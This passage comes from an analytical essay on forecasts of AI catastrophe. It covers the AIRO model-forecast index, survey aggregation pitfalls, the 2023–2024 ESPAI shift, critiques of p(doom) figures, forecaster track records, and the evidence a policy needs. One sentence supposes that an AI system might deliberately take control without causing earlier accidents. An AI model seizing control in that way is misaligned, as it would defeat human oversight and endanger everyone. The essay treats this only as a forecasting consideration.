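The Forecasting Research Institute bases its case for AIRO mainly on ForecastBench, its forecasting benchmark, on which an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026. That result is good evidence about questions whose answers become known within a reasonable time, since ForecastBench can score those. It is much weaker evidence about 2050, for the same reason that superforecasters' track records are.

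AIRO's forecasts of smaller incidents can be tested earlier than forecasts of larger disasters. If a model turned out to be badly wrong about cyberattacks, there would be less reason to trust it on larger disasters. A good record on cyberattacks would be weaker evidence, because a model could be right about them and still be wrong about larger disasters.

#### Whether the models add anything to human estimates

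Models that search the web can find the XPT, LEAP and ESPAI results, news coverage of Hubinger's "more than 10%", and AIRO's own earlier forecasts. Even without searching, a model may have learned such figures in training. An index that averaged AIRO with LEAP could therefore count LEAP's experts twice.

The models' figure for 2050 is three times LEAP's, so they aren't simply repeating it. However, AIRO's figures are very close to those of the XPT's AI experts at all three dates. This may be a coincidence, or the models may start from a well-known published forecast and adjust it slightly. In that case, AIRO would add little to what was already available in 2022.

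Some evidence suggests that models can contribute information of their own on short-range questions. In one test on prediction-market questions, an AI forecaster was less accurate than the market consensus, but combining the two was more accurate than using the consensus alone. Nobody can run that test for a catastrophe in 2050, so the institute could instead run the models with and without access to pages with human estimates of AI risk. If the forecasts stayed the same, that would rule out copying during the search, though not copying from training data. The sources each model lists would also show how often it relied on such pages.

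The four models may also share errors with one another, since they come from only two companies and have probably learned from much of the same text. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n forecasts are equally uncertain, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, four models are worth 1.6 independent ones. With 0.9, they are worth 1.1. Adding more models doesn't help much, because at a correlation of 0.5 even a hundred are worth slightly less than two. Nobody knows the correlation for forecasts of catastrophe, but it would be optimistic to treat AIRO's median as the verdict of four separate minds. Human experts who have read the same books face the same discount.

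AIRO's conditional forecasts may be its most distinctive contribution, because people tire of answering so many variations of a question. As of 10 September, the median forecast for the best capability score in March 2027 was 176. When the score was set at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, that model's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. So, unlike the invented clock, AIRO should respond mainly to progress faster than the models forecast.

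### Trends that nobody's opinion explains

Groups A and B show how an index can move in the wrong direction. In the first year, a survey has equal numbers from each group and a median of 10%. By the second year, every member of both groups has raised their estimate by two percentage points, but the survey now has three respondents from group B for every one from group A.

| | Group A median | Group B median | Mix of A to B | Pooled median | Pooled mean |
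|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 30% | 5% | 1:1 | 10% | 17.1% |
| Second year | 32% | 7% | 1:3 | 7% | 12.7% |
| Second year, if the mix had not changed | 32% | 7% | 1:1 | 12% | 19.1% |

The median falls from 10% to 7% because the change in the mix lowers it by five points, while the change in opinion raises it by two. A newspaper could still report that fear of AI has dropped by almost a third. The mean also falls, so switching to it doesn't help.

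The simplest protection is to publish each group's median separately, since the changes from 30% to 32% and from 5% to 7% show the true direction. The organisers can also keep each group's weight fixed from year to year, much as a price index tracks the same basket of goods. Fixed weights work only if the organisers can tell who belongs to which group. Following the same people over time is better still, as long as those who drop out resemble those who stay. When an index has to replace a component, its builder can calculate the old and new versions for the same date, so readers can see how much of the jump comes from the replacement.

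Deadlines can also make an estimate rise or fall when the forecaster's views haven't changed. AIRO's models put an AI catastrophe at 0.01% within 12 months and 0.47% by the end of 2030. That leaves about 0.46% for the three years and four months after the first 12 months, or an average of 0.14% a year. Even if the models' forecasts for each period never changed, the 12-month figure would have to rise about fourteenfold at some point before 2030, and a chart of it would look like growing alarm. The "by 2030" figure, by contrast, has to shrink towards zero as the deadline approaches and nothing happens, so it can fall even while a forecaster becomes more worried.

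### Did researchers' estimates double between 2023 and 2024?

AI Impacts ran the fourth ESPAI in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median rose from 5% to 10% between the two surveys, and Globaia sums up the main result as a doubling of the median AI researcher's figure. The rest of the results show a much smaller change.

The table combines details of the 2024 round from Portfolio and Hanania with the 2023 results from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). The 2023 figures for "all three versions" are averages across the three wordings of the extinction question, weighted by how many people answered each.

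| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who was on the list | Authors at six venues in 2022 | Authors at the same venues in 2023 |
| Email addresses invited | 20,066 | 19,874 |
| People who responded | 2,778 | 2,052 |
| People in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median, undated question on AI advances | 5% | 10% |
| Mean, undated question on AI advances | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Mean, all three versions | 16.6% | 18.2% |
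| Share giving 10% or more, all three versions | 46.5% | 51% |
| Middle half of the answers | 19 points wide | 1% to 25% |

The share of respondents giving 10% or more rose by about 4.5 percentage points. This doubled the median because answers cluster at 5% and 10% and the share happened to cross one half. The mean rose by about two points, roughly an eighth of its earlier value. With the 2022 round included, the three medians for the undated question were 5%, 5% and 10%, which looks like no change followed by a jump, while the means were 15.7%, 16.2% and 18.3%.

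The most worried quarter of respondents also seems to have given slightly higher estimates in 2024, while the least worried quarter answered much as before. In 2023 the median was 5% and the middle half of answers spanned 19 points, so the upper quartile must have been between 19% and 24%. It was probably 20%, because people tend to give round numbers. In 2024 it was 25%. The lower quartile was probably 1% in both years.

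The 51% from 2024 covers all three versions, so it shouldn't be compared with either end of the 38% to 51% range that Grace and colleagues gave for 2023. The 38% came from the separate question about "extremely bad" outcomes, and the 51% from 2023 came from the loss-of-control version alone. Comparing the 2024 figure with the 38% would suggest a rise of 13 percentage points, while comparing it with the 51% would suggest no change.

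#### Wording, chance and response rates

A change in wording is an unlikely explanation. AI Impacts describes the questions in the first three rounds as nearly identical, and Portfolio's Hungarian version of the 2024 extinction question has the same elements as the 2023 question.

Chance alone is also unlikely to explain the change. If both rounds were random samples from populations with identical opinions, a gap of 4.5 points or more would appear in fewer than one comparison in a hundred. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about one to eight points.

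The fall in the response rate from 15% to 10% is a more serious problem, though part of it may be due to how the organisers counted. The 15% leaves out addresses that didn't work, and as a share of all the addresses invited, the response fell from about 14% to 10%. A small difference in who stopped replying could account for the entire change. Suppose 46.5% of the researchers on both lists would give at least 10%, and that in 2023 they replied at the same rate as their less worried colleagues. If 11.3% of the more worried researchers and 9.4% of the others replied in 2024, the overall response rate would be just over 10%, and 51% of the replies would give at least 10%, as in the survey, even though no researcher had changed their mind.

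There is no direct evidence that this happened, and some reason to doubt it. AI Impacts notes that the 2016 survey had a somewhat higher response rate than the 2023 survey but the same median for extremely bad outcomes. This is only partly reassuring, because the median can stay at 5% even when the distribution of answers changes considerably.

The organisers also removed 472 of the 2,052 respondents in 2024, almost a quarter, because they had invited them by mistake. If a similar share of the 2023 sample was invited by mistake, the two rounds cover slightly different populations. That would explain the whole change only if about 31% of those extra people in 2023 gave estimates of 10% or more, compared with 51% of the rest, which seems improbable.

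Finally, the list changes every year as new authors join the field and others stop publishing. Since newer researchers and those with a first degree from Asia tended to give higher estimates in 2023, a larger share of either would raise the 2024 figures. Holding region and seniority fixed when comparing the two years would show how much this contributed.

#### How far opinion moved

Other answers in the 2024 round suggest that opinion did shift somewhat. According to Portfolio, respondents saw an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, down from 2047. The estimate had been 2061 in 2016 and 2059 in 2022. The share who would prefer AI to develop "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. But the share who thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern fell from 86% to 83%, so respondents had not become more worried about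 everything. The first two changes could also have occurred because worried people became more willing to take part, so they only partly confirm that opinion shifted.

Concern most likely rose modestly, with about one more researcher in twenty giving 10% or more and the average estimate rising by around two points. Some of that rise may come from who was invited and who replied. The survey's median did double, but this gives a false picture of the typical researcher, who in both years was close to the boundary between answering 5% and answering 10%.

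AI Impacts may already have the data for a better test. Many people publish at these venues year after year, so some probably took part in both rounds. Comparing each person's two answers would remove the effect of changes in who responded. The survey assigns question versions at random, so the comparison would have to use either people who received the same version twice or the question about five long-run outcomes, which goes to every respondent.

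## Judging what use the figure can bear

Researchers can word a question well, reach the right people and calculate the median correctly, and still get a number too unreliable for the decision it is meant to inform. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that this is true of every existing estimate of extinction from AI. They think such numbers make vague fears look like measurements. When they reissued the essay in autumn 2026, they added that the latest estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP.

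### Whether anyone can justify the number

To persuade a sceptic, a forecaster can appeal to past cases, a theory or their own judgement. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a *reference class*. A different class might change the estimate by 20%, which is good enough for selling insurance. For extinction from AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these indicates whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

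A good theory can make up for a lack of recorded cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer large ones are. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Forecasters of AI doom have no equivalent theory. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must do about as many calculations as a brain. Even if they are right, we can't tell from their estimate whether people could control such an AI.

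That leaves judgement, and judgements vary enormously. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter at 0.25% or less. Track records may not show whom to trust, because Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can measure skill at forecasting rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. F always reports it, and G does too unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%. F is the better forecaster, yet if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, G is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. With the logarithmic score, which is based on the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, F would need on the order of a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of outscoring G.

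Much of that large number comes from assuming that F and G answer different questions, so that luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, including about 1,000 on events with a true probability below 1%. Data sets of that size exist. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which forecasts generally matched how often events happened but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. But the problem gets worse as events get rarer. Detecting a forecaster who never goes below 1 in 10,000 would take about 100,000 questions on events even less likely than that. The argument is therefore overstated for risks of around 1%, but it holds for the tiny probabilities that many superforecasters give to extinction.

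Narayanan and Kapoor's remaining objection is that a government owes people an explanation when it limits their freedom. If it bans the open release of AI models, for example, it should be able to tell the companies and users who lose out why the danger justifies their loss. Citing a median expert estimate of 5% is a poor explanation if the experts can't say how they arrived at their estimates.

### Replies from surveyors and forecasters

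Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that policy rests on guesses anyway. A government that decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it is guessing at the size of the benefits and harms, even if nobody writes the guess down. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever makes the decision.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that ignoring the numbers makes a policy neutral, but it doesn't show that the numbers improve the guess. Narayanan and Kapoor also place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, while Grace treats allowing a technology as a bet too. No survey can settle that disagreement, because it depends on whether unrestricted development is a default that needs no defence.

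Narayanan and Kapoor also guess that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One reader of the essay replied that people who consider the risk unknowable can't be confident about this either. The essay recommends policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The same reader asked whether policies shouldn't also do some good if the risk is high, which seems a reasonable addition.

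Grace also argues that the surveys refute the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. She is right, and the median isn't needed to show it. Across the three versions of the 2023 question, about 1,200 researchers put extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation would have answered 0%, those 1,200 would be about one in fifteen of the people Grace and her colleagues reached. On whether concern exists within the field, Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they say policymakers should ignore surveys of this kind. Grace doesn't claim much more than that it exists. She calls the answers rough estimates, and would rather see them lead to urgent, more careful analysis than have people act on the exact figures.

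*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends the use of numbers. People interpret words such as "negligible" very differently, while with numbers they can see exactly how they disagree. Numbers have problems too, as the "1-in-X" experiment showed, but they let people check each other's reasoning. In one of the post's examples, someone puts the risk from AI at one in a million. They think there is a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and if it happened they would raise their estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of arriving at one in a thousand already amounts to one in 100,000, ten times their original estimate. The author seems not to have noticed, but the mistake supports the case for numbers, since nobody could have found it if the person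 had only said "negligible".

The post also argues that changes in a forecast are informative. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The community's forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. During the same weeks, news outlets published confident articles saying that Russia would not invade. But those forecasters had fresh evidence every day and soon learned the answer. People forecasting extinction can at most see who is right about nearer questions and ask whether those people deserve more trust about distant ones.

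### Track records on nearer questions

The best test so far comes from the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Four of the outcomes concerned AI performance, and both groups had thought all four unlikely.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
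|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts came closer than the superforecasters on AI but did worse on some climate technologies, where both groups expected too much progress. Over all 38 questions, the groups were almost equally accurate. This weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's fallback arguments, which is that anyone who does use XPT estimates should prefer the superforecasters' because trained forecasters usually beat specialists.

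The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, by about one standard deviation. Individuals were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Such a record can prove little about extinction, because the no-change rule would correctly predict humanity's survival every year until the year humanity went extinct.

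The institute also checked whether forecasters' accuracy was related to their estimates of long-run risk, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. But the top performers under reciprocal scoring had given unusually low estimates of extinction risk, so picking the best forecasters by accuracy leads to a different conclusion than picking them by reciprocal scoring.

A newer forecast also underestimated the pace of progress. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert expected the best AI system to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that a model reached that score soon after the survey closed. But the score depends on few problems. The model solved five out of 15, and one fewer would have left it at 27%.

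People who worry about AI have forecast its benchmark scores better than its effects in the world. Epoch AI analysed forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecast for a difficult mathematics benchmark was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But they forecast $16 billion in annualised revenue for three leading companies, and the result was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than the rest.

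None of this is strong evidence about extinction by 2100. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, warns that someone can be well calibrated on short, precise questions and poorly calibrated on long, vague ones. An estimate of extinction depends on whether AI systems would seek power, whether safety methods would hold and how governments would react, and benchmark questions test none of these. Unexpectedly fast progress also caused all four of the XPT's AI outcomes, so they are closer to one test than to four. The records do give a reason to distrust a low estimate of extinction that rests mainly on an expectation of slow progress. Someone who expected slow progress, and therefore gave AI a 2% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025 and extinction a low probability, should reconsider both estimates.

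### Separating evidence from ignorance

Lohn would report two other quantities alongside the probability. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence that a catastrophe will happen. *Plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't, and the difference between the two is the degree of ignorance.

Suppose two experts with separate evidence are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. An analyst first has to decide what the other 85% and 80% mean. If they stand for evidence against catastrophe, the analyst multiplies the two experts' figures:

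- both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%
- both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%
- they conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 29%

Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 3% plus 29%, or 32%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so the 3% becomes 3/71, or 4.2%. But the 85% and 80% might instead mean that the experts don't know, in which case they have offered no evidence against catastrophe.

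| What the rest of each expert's 100% means | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against catastrophe, Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against catastrophe, Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Ignorance, either rule | 32% | 100% |

The same two statements can therefore produce a Belief of 3% or of 32%. This is a useful warning against averaging doom estimates without asking what they are based on. It also shows the method's weakness, because a campaigner could quote the 100% and a sceptic the 3%. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange results and that experts would still be putting numbers on something unknowable. His simplest recommendation, which avoids most of these problems, is that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

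### Smaller harms and scenarios

People can check forecasts of smaller disasters, such as AIRO's, but extrapolating from them to large ones is harder. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, describe researchers who assume that deaths from biological attacks, or the sizes of solar flares, follow a *power law*. Under a power law, disasters k times as deadly are k^a times as rare, where a is estimated from past events.

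Suppose AI accidents that kill at least 1,000 people happened once every ten years. A disaster that killed 800 million, about a tenth of humanity, would be 800,000 times as deadly. If the exponent a is 1, the yearly probability of such a disaster is 1 in 8 million. If a is 0.5, it is about 1 in 9,000. A few decades of small accidents might not be enough to tell these two values of a apart, yet the resulting probabilities differ by a factor of nearly 900. Beard and his co-authors found an even larger gap in practice, between two analyses of the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, but their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

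The method also assumes that small and large disasters have the same kind of cause. That is true of asteroids but may not be true of AI, since a system that deliberately took control might cause no accidents beforehand.

Planners can also prepare for a scenario without agreeing on its probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely. It recommends doing the same for AI and deciding in advance which events should prompt a change of plan, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. In Harford's example of what a number can leave out, a maker of mainframe computers had carefully forecast world demand for computing power but hadn't seriously considered whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles.

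### Three uses of one figure

The 2023 ESPAI median of 5% is good enough for only some purposes. Reporting what the profession thinks requires adding the least to the figure, namely who was invited, how many replied and how widely their answers varied. One can say that many AI researchers see a serious risk without citing the median at all. The statement "The typical researcher says 5%" is less reliable, and the median in the next round was 10%.

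Someone *setting research priorities* also has to know how much the research would reduce the risk, and how that compares with other uses of the money. Suppose a funder could spend the same amount on removing either a hundredth of the risk from AI or a tenth of a 1% risk from pandemics. The pandemic programme would reduce total risk by 0.1 percentage points. If AI risk is 5%, the survey median, the AI programme would reduce total risk by 0.05 points, so the pandemic programme comes first. If AI risk is 16.2%, the mean from the same survey, the reduction is 0.16 points and the AI programme comes first.

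Funders have to make such comparisons, and Beard and his co-authors argue that they can't without putting numbers on the risks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses XPT forecasts of biological catastrophes to examine whether faster scientific progress is worth its dangers. It treats the forecasts as the best estimates available but warns that they may be wrong. This seems a fair use of weak numbers, because a funder can spread money across several programmes and change course later. Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers.

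*Justifying a costly rule* requires much more. Let p be the probability of doom, r the share of that risk the rule would remove, and c the rule's cost as a share of what doom would destroy. The expected benefit exceeds the cost if

p × r > c, or p > c / r

If c is 1% and the rule removes half the risk, the rule is worthwhile when p is above 2%. ESPAI's median is above that threshold, but its lower quartile, about 1%, is below it. If the rule removes only a tenth of the risk, the threshold rises to 10%, which is above the median but below the mean. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions increase the risk, r is negative and no value of p justifies the rule. If a government counts all possible future lives as part of the loss, c shrinks almost to zero and nearly any p justifies the rule, a result Narayanan and Kapoor compare to Pascal's wager.

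It therefore helps to work out the threshold before arguing about p, as a doctoral student working on AI risk models suggests in a comment on a post by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. If everyone's estimate is on the same side of the threshold, their disagreement doesn't matter. Otherwise r may deserve more attention than p, and surveys of p(doom) don't measure r.

Forecasters could estimate r by giving p with and without the rule, but the rule might not be what causes the difference. Governments may restrict AI only once it has become frightening. Doom could then be more likely in worlds with restrictions, even if the restrictions help. AI forecasters can't yet solve this problem. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they now match top humans on ordinary questions, but that about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional ones. A government that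 wants a costly rule should therefore also explain how the danger would arise and why the rule would prevent it, so that people who reject the 5% can examine the reasoning for themselves.

### What to publish with an aggregate

AI Impacts describes its headline result as "5% median AI x-risk" (existential risk). That result comes from a 2023 question that set no date for the outcome. The table lists what a reader needs to know about any aggregate and gives those details for this question.

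| Item | Details for the 5% |
|---|---|
| Event | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, caused by future AI advances |
| Deadline | None |
| Condition | None stated |
| Population | People who published at six leading AI venues in 2022 |
| Response rate | 15% of working addresses |
| Number | 1,321 answers to this version of the question |
| Date | October 2023 |
| Quartiles | Probably 1% and 20%, judging from the published spread of 19 points |
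| Median and mean | 5% and 16.2% |
| Affiliation | Median of 5% in both industry and academia, with no separate figure for frontier labs |
| Weights | None, so every answer counts equally |

The headline gives only the median and a loose description of the event. A newspaper could fit the most important missing details into two sentences: "In a 2023 survey that 15% of the invited AI researchers answered, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI will ever cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The average answer was 16%, and nearly half said 10% or more."
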